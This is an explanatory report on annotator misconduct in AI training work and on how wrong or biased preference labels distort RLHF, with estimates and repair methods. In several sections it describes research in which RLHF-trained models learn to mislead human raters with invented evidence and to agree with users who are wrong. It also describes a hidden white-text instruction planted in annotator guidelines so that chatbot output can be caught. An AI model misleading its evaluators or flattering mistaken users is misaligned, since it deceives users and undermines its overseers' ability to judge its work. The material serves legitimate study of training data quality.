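A direct request combined with an obstacle cut the classifier's estimate by over 40%. Asking people to use their own words had no clear effect. The direct request alone reduced admissions much more than it reduced the classifier's estimate, so it may have persuaded more people to hide their AI use than to give it up. But each version had only about 80 participants, and more people admitted using AI when the request came with an obstacle, so chance may explain some of this. The low figures for strong signs when pasting was blocked are partly an artefact, since nobody could paste in stray text from ChatGPT.

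People who break a rule often deny it. Only 11 of the 31 participants who showed strong signs of AI use admitted to it, and so did 31 of the 689 who showed none. Self-reports and checks for signs of AI use therefore each identified people the other missed.

AI use clearly broke the rules only in the versions of the task that directly asked workers not to use it, where the classifier estimated the rate of use at between 16% and 24%. Some of those cases were probably false alarms. In the first group on Prolific, the classifier flagged 9% of the summaries from people who hadn't pasted anything, although a few of these people may have retyped a chatbot's answer.

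Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating. By their measure, the suspected AI summaries were better, keeping 40% of the abstract's key terms compared with 31% for the rest, but they were also more alike. A client who only wants a good summary might have no reason to object, but one who wants to know how different people summarize the abstract would get misleading data.

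### Measurements from 2025

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the US about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted using AI.

On Prolific, 4 of 50 people (8%) were flagged for using AI, compared with 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. Both groups took the same five-minute survey for the same $1.25, so neither the task nor the pay can explain the difference. Everyone had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a good approval record did not guarantee honest work.

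About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. Xu and Malkin think this may indicate coordination. 84% of the accounts used AI, but if one person was running several accounts, the share of people who used AI could be quite different.

In another version on Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked people not to use AI, and they flagged none of the 50 participants. This is limited evidence that the request worked, because they flagged only four people in the baseline version. If the request had made no difference, all four would have been in the baseline group by chance about 6% of the time. In a ten-minute version of the survey, they flagged one of 50 people, so the extra length didn't seem to tempt people to use AI. None of the 150 people on Prolific admitted using AI, including the five whom Xu and Malkin flagged.

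Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, but they had to judge this from other signs, so the figure is hard to compare with the earlier 84%. About 14% submitted answers with no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the tracking code. In addition, 29% gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies, apparently because some people made no effort to write an answer when they couldn't paste one.

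A larger study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, covers 928 participants in three experiments on Prolific between May and July 2025. The researchers used software to flag anyone who pasted text or typed too few keys for the length of the answer, then compared the keystrokes with the answer by hand. About 9% had submitted text that they couldn't have typed, despite measures to deter them. The margin of sampling error is roughly two percentage points either way. The text could have come from another person rather than a chatbot, and the flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with someone else in the study.

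The flagged participants outperformed the rest on the experiments' tasks by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but answered the questionnaires less consistently. Similarly, Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of their suspected AI users passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, although current chatbots answer it easily. Most of those suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so the gap may be due to the platform. Still, some people probably use a chatbot for the writing and click through the rest. An annotator who did this on a preference task could submit a polished explanation for a guessed score.

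The estimates of AI use on Prolific from 2023 (a third) and 2025 (under a tenth) aren't directly comparable, partly because the studies set different tasks. Summarizing an abstract suits a chatbot much better than giving an opinion about drones. The newer studies also look for pasted text, which misses anyone who retypes an answer. Prolific may have improved its screening too.

In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI text in them. A researcher who found one suspicious answer in a thousand would be among the 44, so the figure doesn't show how many workers used AI. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it, though Velutharambath and colleagues hadn't asked them not to.

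### Detection errors

Most of the 44 researchers relied on weak evidence to judge whether workers had used AI. Nearly two-thirds cited an AI-like writing style, and the same number cited unusually fast work. Five used automatic detectors. On this basis, 39% rejected submissions and 39% blocked workers.

Speed is a poor sign of AI use. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the journal version of the 2023 experiment on Prolific, reports that people who admitted using AI spent 22% less time on the task than the others. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the rest, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though that difference could be due to chance. A reviewer who looks for fast work might accuse an honest annotator who works quickly and miss a slow one who pastes from ChatGPT.

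Two people who read the answers in Xu and Malkin's survey suspected 18% of participants of using AI. The test based on copying and admissions flagged 23%, and each method flagged some people whom the other cleared. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, so nobody knows which method was right.

These errors affect both the estimated rate of cheating and the people accused of it. Let π be the share of workers who use AI, *s* the share of those users that a check catches, and *f* the share of honest workers that it wrongly flags. Then

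$$\text{share flagged} = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a check catches 80% of workers who use AI and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If 5% of a group use AI, the check flags 8.75% of the group, and more than half of the people it flags didn't use AI. If 80% use AI, it flags 65%, and fewer than 2% of the people it flags didn't use AI. The same check could therefore be a reasonable basis for rejecting work on Mechanical Turk but a very poor one for firing people from a carefully recruited team.

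The share of workers a check flags can be well above or below the true rate. If a check flags 8% of workers, the formula gives a true rate of 4% with the error rates just given. If a stricter check that catches 60% of users and wrongly flags 1% of honest people also flags 8% of workers, the true rate is about 12%.

Prolific's own tool may be a better check. It caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific. With only 124 surveys from people, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 2.4%. At that rate, a vendor the size of Mercor, with 30,000 contractors, could wrongly accuse about 700 people. A survey completed entirely by a chatbot is also probably easier to detect than a single pasted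 paragraph.

Some researchers instead set traps for annotators who use chatbots. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) hired machine learning experts to compare AI-written research plans. During a pilot, they caught one annotator using a language model. They then added lines of white text to the instructions, invisible on a white page, which anyone who copied the whole document into a chatbot would also copy. One line was an instruction to include the phrase "light-weight to create" in the answer. They also warned annotators against using AI and had the annotation company enforce a strict ban.

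A trap like this should seldom catch honest people, because few would write that phrase by accident, though screen-reading software might read the hidden line aloud to a blind annotator. It misses anyone who copies only part of the document or checks the chatbot's answer before submitting it, so its count of chatbot users is a minimum.

Vendors sometimes ban workers by mistake. In 2025, Business Insider reviewed 85 project documents that Scale AI had left open to anyone with a link, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents included lists of workers marked for "cheating" and of workers "mistakenly banned". Using the number of bans to measure misconduct would wrongly count the second group as cheats, along with innocent people whose bans the company never reversed.

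### AI use and sabotage by developers' contractors

The evidence of AI use on OpenAI's projects includes an internal document and Cox's interviews with three contractors. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, confirmed that it removes people who use AI but did not say how many.

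One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". In a group of 5,000, that could mean 50 people (1%) or 500 (10%). Another contractor described chat channels where people post an example and ask whether it is AI, and said the answer is usually yes. But people post examples that already look suspicious, so the answers don't indicate how common AI use is in ordinary submissions.

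The internal document forbids reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that they are unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. These precautions are sensible, but they leave the decision to human judgement, and nobody has published how often reviewers are wrong.

The sabotage case rests on one person's admission. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material. Security researchers worry about this kind of sabotage, but one admission gives no basis for estimating how common it is, since saboteurs who want to continue have good reason to keep quiet.

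### Spam on a Google project

The best-documented case of large-scale spam comes from Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained in 2025. The documents cover Bulba Experts, a programme meant to use specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT.

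One former worker alleged that nobody verified the degrees that clients required. A former manager of the review queue recalled Scale AI assigning 800 spammers to the team at once, and said there weren't enough staff to track them all down. Other former workers said that spammers often got paid, and that some came back after being caught.

Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents show it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Most of the evidence is about what workers submitted rather than what Google received, so both accounts could be largely true. Annotators could have submitted huge amounts of spam and Scale AI could have filtered out most of it. The former manager's account suggests a good deal got through, but neither side has given the share of tasks that were spam before or after filtering.

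The word "spam" also covers more than misconduct. Someone without the right degree who writes a wrong answer may be doing their best on work that the vendor should never have assigned to them. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, the type of detector that OpenAI's reviewers must now avoid, so some people may have been wrongly labeled as spammers. Scale AI also used memos and guidelines to exclude contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which would have removed honest workers too.

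### Trade in annotator accounts

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in online groups that trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. People in lower-paid countries look for accounts registered in Europe or North America, where the same work pays more. The registered owner and the person who does the tasks split the earnings. One man in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half the earnings, and he showed the reporters the account. Another showed them records of work on an Italian account.

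These are admissions supported by some evidence, but the claims about scale come from traders who are trying to sell accounts. One said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. Another said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. A third took $100 from the reporters for an account, then demanded more money without handing over the account. Some of the advertised accounts may not exist, so counting advertisements could overstate the trade. It would also miss people who lend accounts to relatives or friends, since they have no need to advertise.

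Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It didn't directly answer whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. A worker in Germany said the company had started banning many more people. The increase could mean more fraud, better detection or more wrongful bans.

One Kenyan worker told the reporters that poor work gets an account suspended, so it takes good work to keep one open. A survey like Xu and Malkin's would miss him if he wrote his own answers.

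### Fraud and suspected infiltration at Mercor

Vendor employees can also cheat. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told staff early in 2026 that an employee had embezzled company money. Former colleagues told Forbes that the employee had managed the Anthropic account, recruited a brother and father as experts, and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor said that it had recovered the money and that no customer had lost any. The former account manager declined to comment.

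The company's own statements confirm that improper payments took place, but the details come from anonymous former staff. One of them told Gazetteer SF that the father, a computer scientist, had done most of the project. If so, the client may have received competent work, but largely from one person, when it may have expected the judgement of several experts. The same source said that Mercor's payroll system couldn't make daily payments, so the manager often paid contractors through a payment app and recorded the money as special bonuses. Early employees supposedly joked about this. Mercor's spokesperson said the founders hadn't known.

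According to Forbes, this was discovered because contractors had received more than Mercor billed Anthropic for several projects. None of the usual checks on annotators would have caught it. Comparing payments with invoices is simple, but it only works if someone outside the project does it.

The evidence of infiltration is much weaker. Several people told Forbes that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past identity checks. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced a man to nine years in prison for placing North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies. His network had stolen the identities of more than 80 Americans. That case makes the suspicion at Mercor plausible but doesn't prove it. Workers placed this way may also want only the salary, in which case their labels could be good.

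### Other companies' files

Experts can also supply material they have no right to share. If a vendor asks a banker for a realistic financial model, the banker could save days of work by uploading one from a former employer. A reviewer might give it top marks because it would be real professional work.

*Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports at least seven class actions against Mercor following a data breach. Plaintiffs allege, among other things, that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. This has not yet been proven, and Mercor strongly disputes what it calls the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits. Even if a court agreed with the plaintiffs, it would still have to work out who was responsible, because an annotator might have hidden where a file came from, or Mercor might have encouraged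 people to bring their old work.

The breach allegedly exposed recordings of job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. If so, Mercor has far more evidence about how its annotators work than any academic study has collected.

### What the evidence supports about frequency

Internal documents, workers' admissions and companies' own statements all show that some annotators use AI to do their work or submit spam. Both have occurred on projects for two of the largest developers, and at a vendor that pays well. People also sell and share accounts, though nobody outside the platforms knows how many. The evidence of deliberate sabotage is a single admission, and North Korean infiltration of Mercor is only suspected.

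None of these cases shows how common misconduct is. Reporters hear from people who have lost their jobs or have a grievance, which may exaggerate the problem, while the most careful cheats go unreported, which hides some of it. The number of press stories is therefore almost useless as a guide.

The best estimates of AI use are the 8% and 9% from Prolific, where participants wrote short answers and researchers could watch them type. Similar rates are a reasonable expectation for screened annotators doing short written tasks, but only as a starting point. Mercor pays far more than Prolific, tracks its contractors' screens and dismisses those it catches cheating, which should make cheating less common. But its tasks take hours and are often tedious, which makes a chatbot more tempting. The 84% from Mechanical Turk shows how common AI use can be on an open platform, but it is not an estimate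 for the whole industry.

Preference labels are even harder to assess. An annotator can ask a chatbot which answer is better and select that answer without pasting any text into the form. The methods in these studies would not detect this unless the project required a written explanation, as NVIDIA's did. They would also miss an annotator who guesses.

### Figures that vendors could publish

Vendors could answer much of this from their own records. The most useful figures would be:

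- the number of active annotators and accepted tasks for each type of work;
- the number of people removed for AI use, false identity, spam or sabotage, and how many the vendor later reinstated;
- the share of breaches in a random sample of accepted work, including work that nobody had suspected;
- the error rates of the vendor's checks, measured on work that people did under supervision and on work that staff deliberately produced with a chatbot;
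- the share of bad work that the vendor removed before delivery, and the share that the client found afterwards.

The random sample matters most because it covers people who didn't look suspicious. If the true rate of misconduct is around 5%, a vendor would need to examine about 1,800 randomly chosen annotators to estimate it to within one percentage point. That is 6% of Mercor's contractors. The vendor would then correct the estimate using the measured error rates, which would widen the margin of error somewhat.

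A vendor with two separate checks could also estimate how many cheaters both miss. Suppose tracking software catches 60 people and reviewers catch 50, with 30 on both lists. The software caught 30 of the reviewers' 50, or 60%. If the checks are independent and neither flags honest workers, the software's 60 catches are about 60% of all cheaters, so about 100 people cheated. The two checks together caught 80, so about 20 escaped. If both checks rely on the same signs, the number who escaped is probably higher.

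To clarify the dispute over Google's data, Scale AI would need to release only two numbers: the share of submissions it rejected as spam and the share of delivered work Google rejected as spam. These figures wouldn't teach anyone how to avoid detection. But a vendor that searches hard for cheating will report more of it than a rival that barely looks, and may lose customers for its honesty. Clients could remove this disadvantage by requiring every vendor to check a random sample in the same way.

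## How much bad feedback harms a model, and how much can be repaired

The harm bad labels do depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their number. Random guesses weaken what the reward model learns, but a shortcut that many annotators share can teach the model the wrong thing. Honest annotators take shortcuts too, so most of the research covers bad labels whatever their cause.

### Random errors and shared ones

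Suppose 80% of careful annotators would prefer answer A, but annotators toss a coin for 30% of their labels. A then gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71% of the labels. It still wins, and would keep winning with any share of coin tosses below 100%. But the coin tosses make each label less informative. A is now 21 points above an even split instead of 30, so the developer needs about twice as many labels to be equally sure that A is better.

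Now suppose annotators pick the longer answer for 30% of their labels, without reading either answer. If only 40% of careful annotators prefer the longer answer, it gets 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1, or 58% of the labels. It wins even though most careful annotators prefer the shorter one, and more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the reward model's error.

If annotators use this shortcut for a share *m* of their labels, the longer answer wins whenever the share of careful people who prefer it is above

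$$\frac{1-2m}{2(1-m)}$$

The threshold is 29% when *m* is 30% and 47% when *m* is 5%, so a rare shortcut reverses the result only on pairs that were nearly tied.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler of Google measured how wrong labels affect a finished model. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its labels as correct. A smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, then wrote pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers used the reward model to label the better answer in each pair, made a chosen share of the labels wrong, and trained the small model on them with DPO. They counted how often its new answers beat those it gave before this training.

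When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong. At 50%, where the labels were random, training made the model worse.

Datasets may start at very different points on this curve. Gao and colleagues collected estimates that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are labelled wrongly, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts Anthropic's dataset at 39%. These figures probably count some honest disagreement as error. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies that each was wrong only about 16% of the time if their errors were independent and all pairs were equally hard.

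If annotators began guessing on a fifth of their items, an error rate of 16% would rise to about 23%, and one of 39% would rise to about 41%. The second rise is smaller because many of the replaced labels were already wrong, but win rate falls faster at higher error rates. Based on Gao and colleagues' figures, either rise would lower the win rate by at most about 7 points. This loss would be real but not disastrous, provided the guesses are random.

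Later work shows why a developer might not notice even larger losses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing some labels at random. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers halved once about 16% of labels were reversed, compared with 33% for the larger model.

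A smaller gap does no harm if the answers stay in the right order, so Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers. The more labels were reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and with 50% reversed they were no better than random. Yet the reward models scored their picks higher as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbot was improving.

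### Whether the type of error matters

Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of wrong labels matters but the type doesn't. At the same error rate, they found no significant difference between errors spread evenly over all pairs and errors that fell mostly on close pairs.

Wu found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed 40% of the smaller reward model's preferences, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Reversing the labels on the clearest 30% changed only 23%.

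The two results are compatible. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, labels on close pairs were at worst random, whereas Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, making them consistently wrong. Neither experiment tested a shared shortcut, such as favouring longer answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping randomly chosen pairs as a standard protocol, but experiments that follow it can't measure the effect of a shared shortcut.

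Some systematic errors are nearly harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded labels scored 84% on a benchmark. It scored between 81% and 85% when the labels were systematically shifted, depending on the size of the shift, and 80% when a quarter of the labels were random instead. A constant shift along a rating scale need not favour any particular kind of answer, so the reward model can still learn to rank most answers correctly.

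### How raters' shortcuts become a chatbot's habits

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training can magnify a modest bias in the labels. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users who are wrong. In a simple case of their model, the reward model gives every answer that agrees with the user a score higher by *g*, and all else is equal. RLHF then changes the odds that the chatbot agrees:

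$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{kg}$$

The number *k* measures how hard the training pushes for high scores. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 58% of the time and the correction 42% of the time, *g* is about 0.32. A chatbot that agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before training would then agree with them 37% of the time at *k* = 1, 68% at *k* = 5 and 92% at *k* = 10.

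Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models for this bias using prompts that contained a user's mistake. For each prompt, the models scored 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

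Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the same person writes a prompt and labels the answers, because that person may share the misconception. If they are right, giving the two jobs to different people would reduce sycophancy as well as making backdoors harder to plant.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, for three shortcuts:

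- **Confidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge.
- **Agreement.** When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with it on 24% to 63% of questions that they otherwise got right.
- **Length.** The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, had overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

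Human raters may not be the only source of these biases, since some preference for length seems to come from the way reward models learn. When Wu reversed half of the labels, so that they carried no information about quality, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Fixing one shortcut can also affect another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a chatbot to exploit either length or agreement also made it exploit the other more. It also notes that longer answers sometimes score higher because they contain more information, so removing all preference for length would make the reward model worse.

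### Careful raters who are misled

Raters can also give wrong labels because the chatbot has learned to persuade them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages and ten students to judge computer programs. Raters had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They judged work that a model had produced before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

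| Task | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong work accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that raters typically wrote.

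Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training, described in their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* On the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

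When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. Cutting the passages again removed most of this gain. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters also work with limited information.

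Chandna and colleagues tested only the first setup in the table and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that RLHF can in principle teach a chatbot to mislead people. Their criticism doesn't change the finding that human raters accepted more of the wrong answers. But it greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, at least when the reward model has the information needed to judge whether an answer is right.

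The original design may still resemble rushed annotation work. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the raters couldn't have read them in full in three minutes. Even before RLHF, the raters were wrong more than 40% of the time, and working more diligently within that limit wouldn't have brought their error rate close to zero.

### Estimating who is reliable

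If several people label each pair, a developer can estimate their reliability without an answer key. Dawid and Skene published the usual method in 1979. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability in turn, using each estimate to improve the other.

Suppose three annotators label the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 44. Annotator 1 disagrees with the other two on 12, annotator 2 on 14, and annotator 3 on 30. In a simplified version of the method, each annotator has a single reliability, *a*, and the two answers in each pair are equally likely to be better.

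1. The developer takes the majority vote as the truth. Annotator 1 matches it on 88 pairs, annotator 2 on 86 and annotator 3 on 70, so the first estimates of reliability are 88%, 86% and 70%.
2. These estimates give the odds that the majority is right about each pair. The developer multiplies together *a*/(1 − *a*) for everyone in the majority, then divides by the same quantity for anyone who disagreed. Where annotator 1 disagrees, the odds are about 2 to 1, or 66%.
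3. The developer recalculates each annotator's reliability, now giving partial credit. Annotator 1 gets 0.34 of a correct answer for each of the 12 lone votes. The new estimates are 86%, 84% and 63%.
4. The developer repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing, which happens at 90%, 80% and 60%.

| Who disagrees | Pairs | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, at the end |
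|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| Annotator 1 | 12 | 66% | 40% |
| Annotator 2 | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| Annotator 3 | 30 | 95% | 96% |

By the end, the method uses annotator 1's label even when the other two annotators disagree with it. If the final estimates are correct, it gets 90% of pairs right, compared with 87.6% for majority voting. Using annotator 1 alone would have been just as accurate, but the developer didn't know beforehand whom to trust. The developer also now knows that an expert's time would be best spent on the 12 pairs where annotator 1 disagreed with the other two.

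The method can even use a saboteur's labels. Someone who always picks the worse answer has a reliability near zero, so each of their votes is strong evidence for the other answer. This would fail for a saboteur who lies on only one topic, because their overall reliability would stay high.

In simulations with hostile annotators for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the full method recovered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting. Without hostile annotators, the advantage was 3 to 3.5 points. A simpler rule, which gave annotators more weight each time they agreed with the consensus, barely helped, because mediocre annotators soon reached the same maximum weight as experts. The simulated annotators made independent errors, which suits the Dawid-Skene method, but real annotators' errors may not be independent.

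The method can fail when annotators' errors are not independent, as when annotators collude. Suppose annotator 1 is right 90% of the time, while the other two submit answers from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. The two always agree, so their answer is always the majority answer. The first step rates them as 100% accurate and annotator 1 as 66% accurate, and repeating the steps doesn't change these ratings. The same happens if two annotators honestly share a misconception. If all three believe the same invented quotation, the method will be almost certain of the wrong answer.

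Items with known answers can help show which annotators are reliable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started its estimates from 400 items that people had labelled. But colluders will still look reliable if they recognise the known items or if their chatbot gets them right.

The basic method also treats every item as equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension, GLAD, that also estimates difficulty. A developer still needs several labels for each pair, which costs more. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes adding a trained model's predictions as if they came from another annotator. If that model learned from the same annotators, it may have learned their shortcuts, and its predictions would then appear to confirm them.

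### Correcting the training for wrong labels

Another approach is to leave the labels alone and change how the model learns from them. Liu and colleagues point out that standard training assumes labels follow people's true preferences. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) instead assumes that each label has a known probability ε of being reversed.

Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for predictions that don't fit the labels. Let *L* be the loss for a label as recorded, and *L*′ the loss if the label were reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues replace *L* with

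$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss for the true label. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. When it is reversed, *L* and *L*′ swap places. Averaging the two cases cancels the terms for the false label. The terms for the true label add up to its loss times (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, and the division removes that factor.

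The correction makes the loss noisier, so the model needs more data. For a simplified type of model, Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of labels needed grows by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

| Labels reversed | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

Cutting the share of reversed labels from 30% to 20% is worth roughly as much as having 2.25 times as many labels, so a developer could pay up to about 2.25 times as much per label for the more accurate labels.

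Chowdhury and colleagues tested a correction for reversed labels by training a small model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the 10,000 labels reversed. The model's average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the correction, the same as with clean labels. When they used a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The task was easy, and the labels were reversed at random, as the correction assumes.

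The correction can make the result worse when the errors aren't random. In the earlier example, the longer answer got 58% of the labels although only 40% of careful annotators preferred it. A developer who knew that 30% of labels were careless, and assumed they were chosen by coin toss, would set ε to 15%. The corrected preference would be (0.58 − 0.15)/0.7, or 61%, so the wrong answer would win by a larger margin. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) lists cognitive errors and social biases among the causes of bad labels, and neither is likely to be random.

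Correcting for reversed labels can also erase a minority's preferences. Suppose 70% of people sincerely prefer A and 30% prefer B. If the developer mistakes all this disagreement for reversed labels and sets ε, the assumed error rate, to 30%, the corrected preference for A is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4, or 100%. The real error rate is hard to know, and in practice Chowdhury and colleagues try several values of ε and use the one that works best.

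### Filtering with a reward model

Developers can also delete doubtful labels. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs where a reward model scored one response clearly above the other. This didn't help when labels were reversed at random, since those errors are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. It did help when the errors fell mainly on close pairs, even at a setting that discarded over half of the data. Stricter settings left too little data to learn from.

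These results are probably too favourable, because Gao and colleagues filtered with the same reward model that had defined which labels were correct. A developer has no such model, and a reward model trained on the existing labels will reproduce their errors.

In the longer-answer example, 58 of every 100 labels favour the longer answer, including the 30 careless ones. The other 42 favour the shorter answer, and all of them are careful. A reward model trained on these labels would score the longer answer higher. If the developer then deleted every label that disagreed with the reward model, they would lose all 42 of those careful labels, and the share of careless labels would rise from 30% to 52%.

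Filters can delete minority views in the same way. Wu cites research that found that disagreements on more than 30% of examples came from systematic differences rather than random noise. If the people in the minority share a language, religion or profession, a filter that removes unusual labels could remove most of what the developer hired them to provide. The developer could check for this by comparing disagreement across groups before deleting anything, but only if it knew who its annotators were.

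Going back to the annotators may not help much either. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On some trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and often explained why the rejected answer was better. A sensible written explanation is therefore weak evidence that the label matches what the annotator chose.

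A developer can instead repair the reward model after training. Fein and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished long answers from short ones, and removed it. This reduced the length bias with little loss of general accuracy, and a similar change reduced the bias against hedging. The method didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with users. Every change that made the reward models side less with mistaken users also made them worse in some other way, such as making them side less with users who were right.

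### An experiment that would settle the value of quality control

These studies don't show how much a leading developer should spend on checking its annotators, partly because the models were small. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters, Wu's reward models had at most 2 billion, and the largest model Chowdhury and colleagues trained had 7 billion. The researchers also chose the errors themselves in the noise experiments, but the dispute is largely about which errors real annotators make.

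A developer could measure this harm, and how much of it can be repaired, by spending the same amount on labels from each of three groups of annotators, using its usual vendors and the same kinds of prompts. The first group would work under the usual checks. The second would get paid reading time, hidden test questions and expert review, which would leave money for fewer labels. The third would work with minimal checks and produce the most labels. The developer would train the same starting model on each set of labels, and once more on the third set after applying the best available repairs. It would need to repeat each training run several times because results vary by chance.

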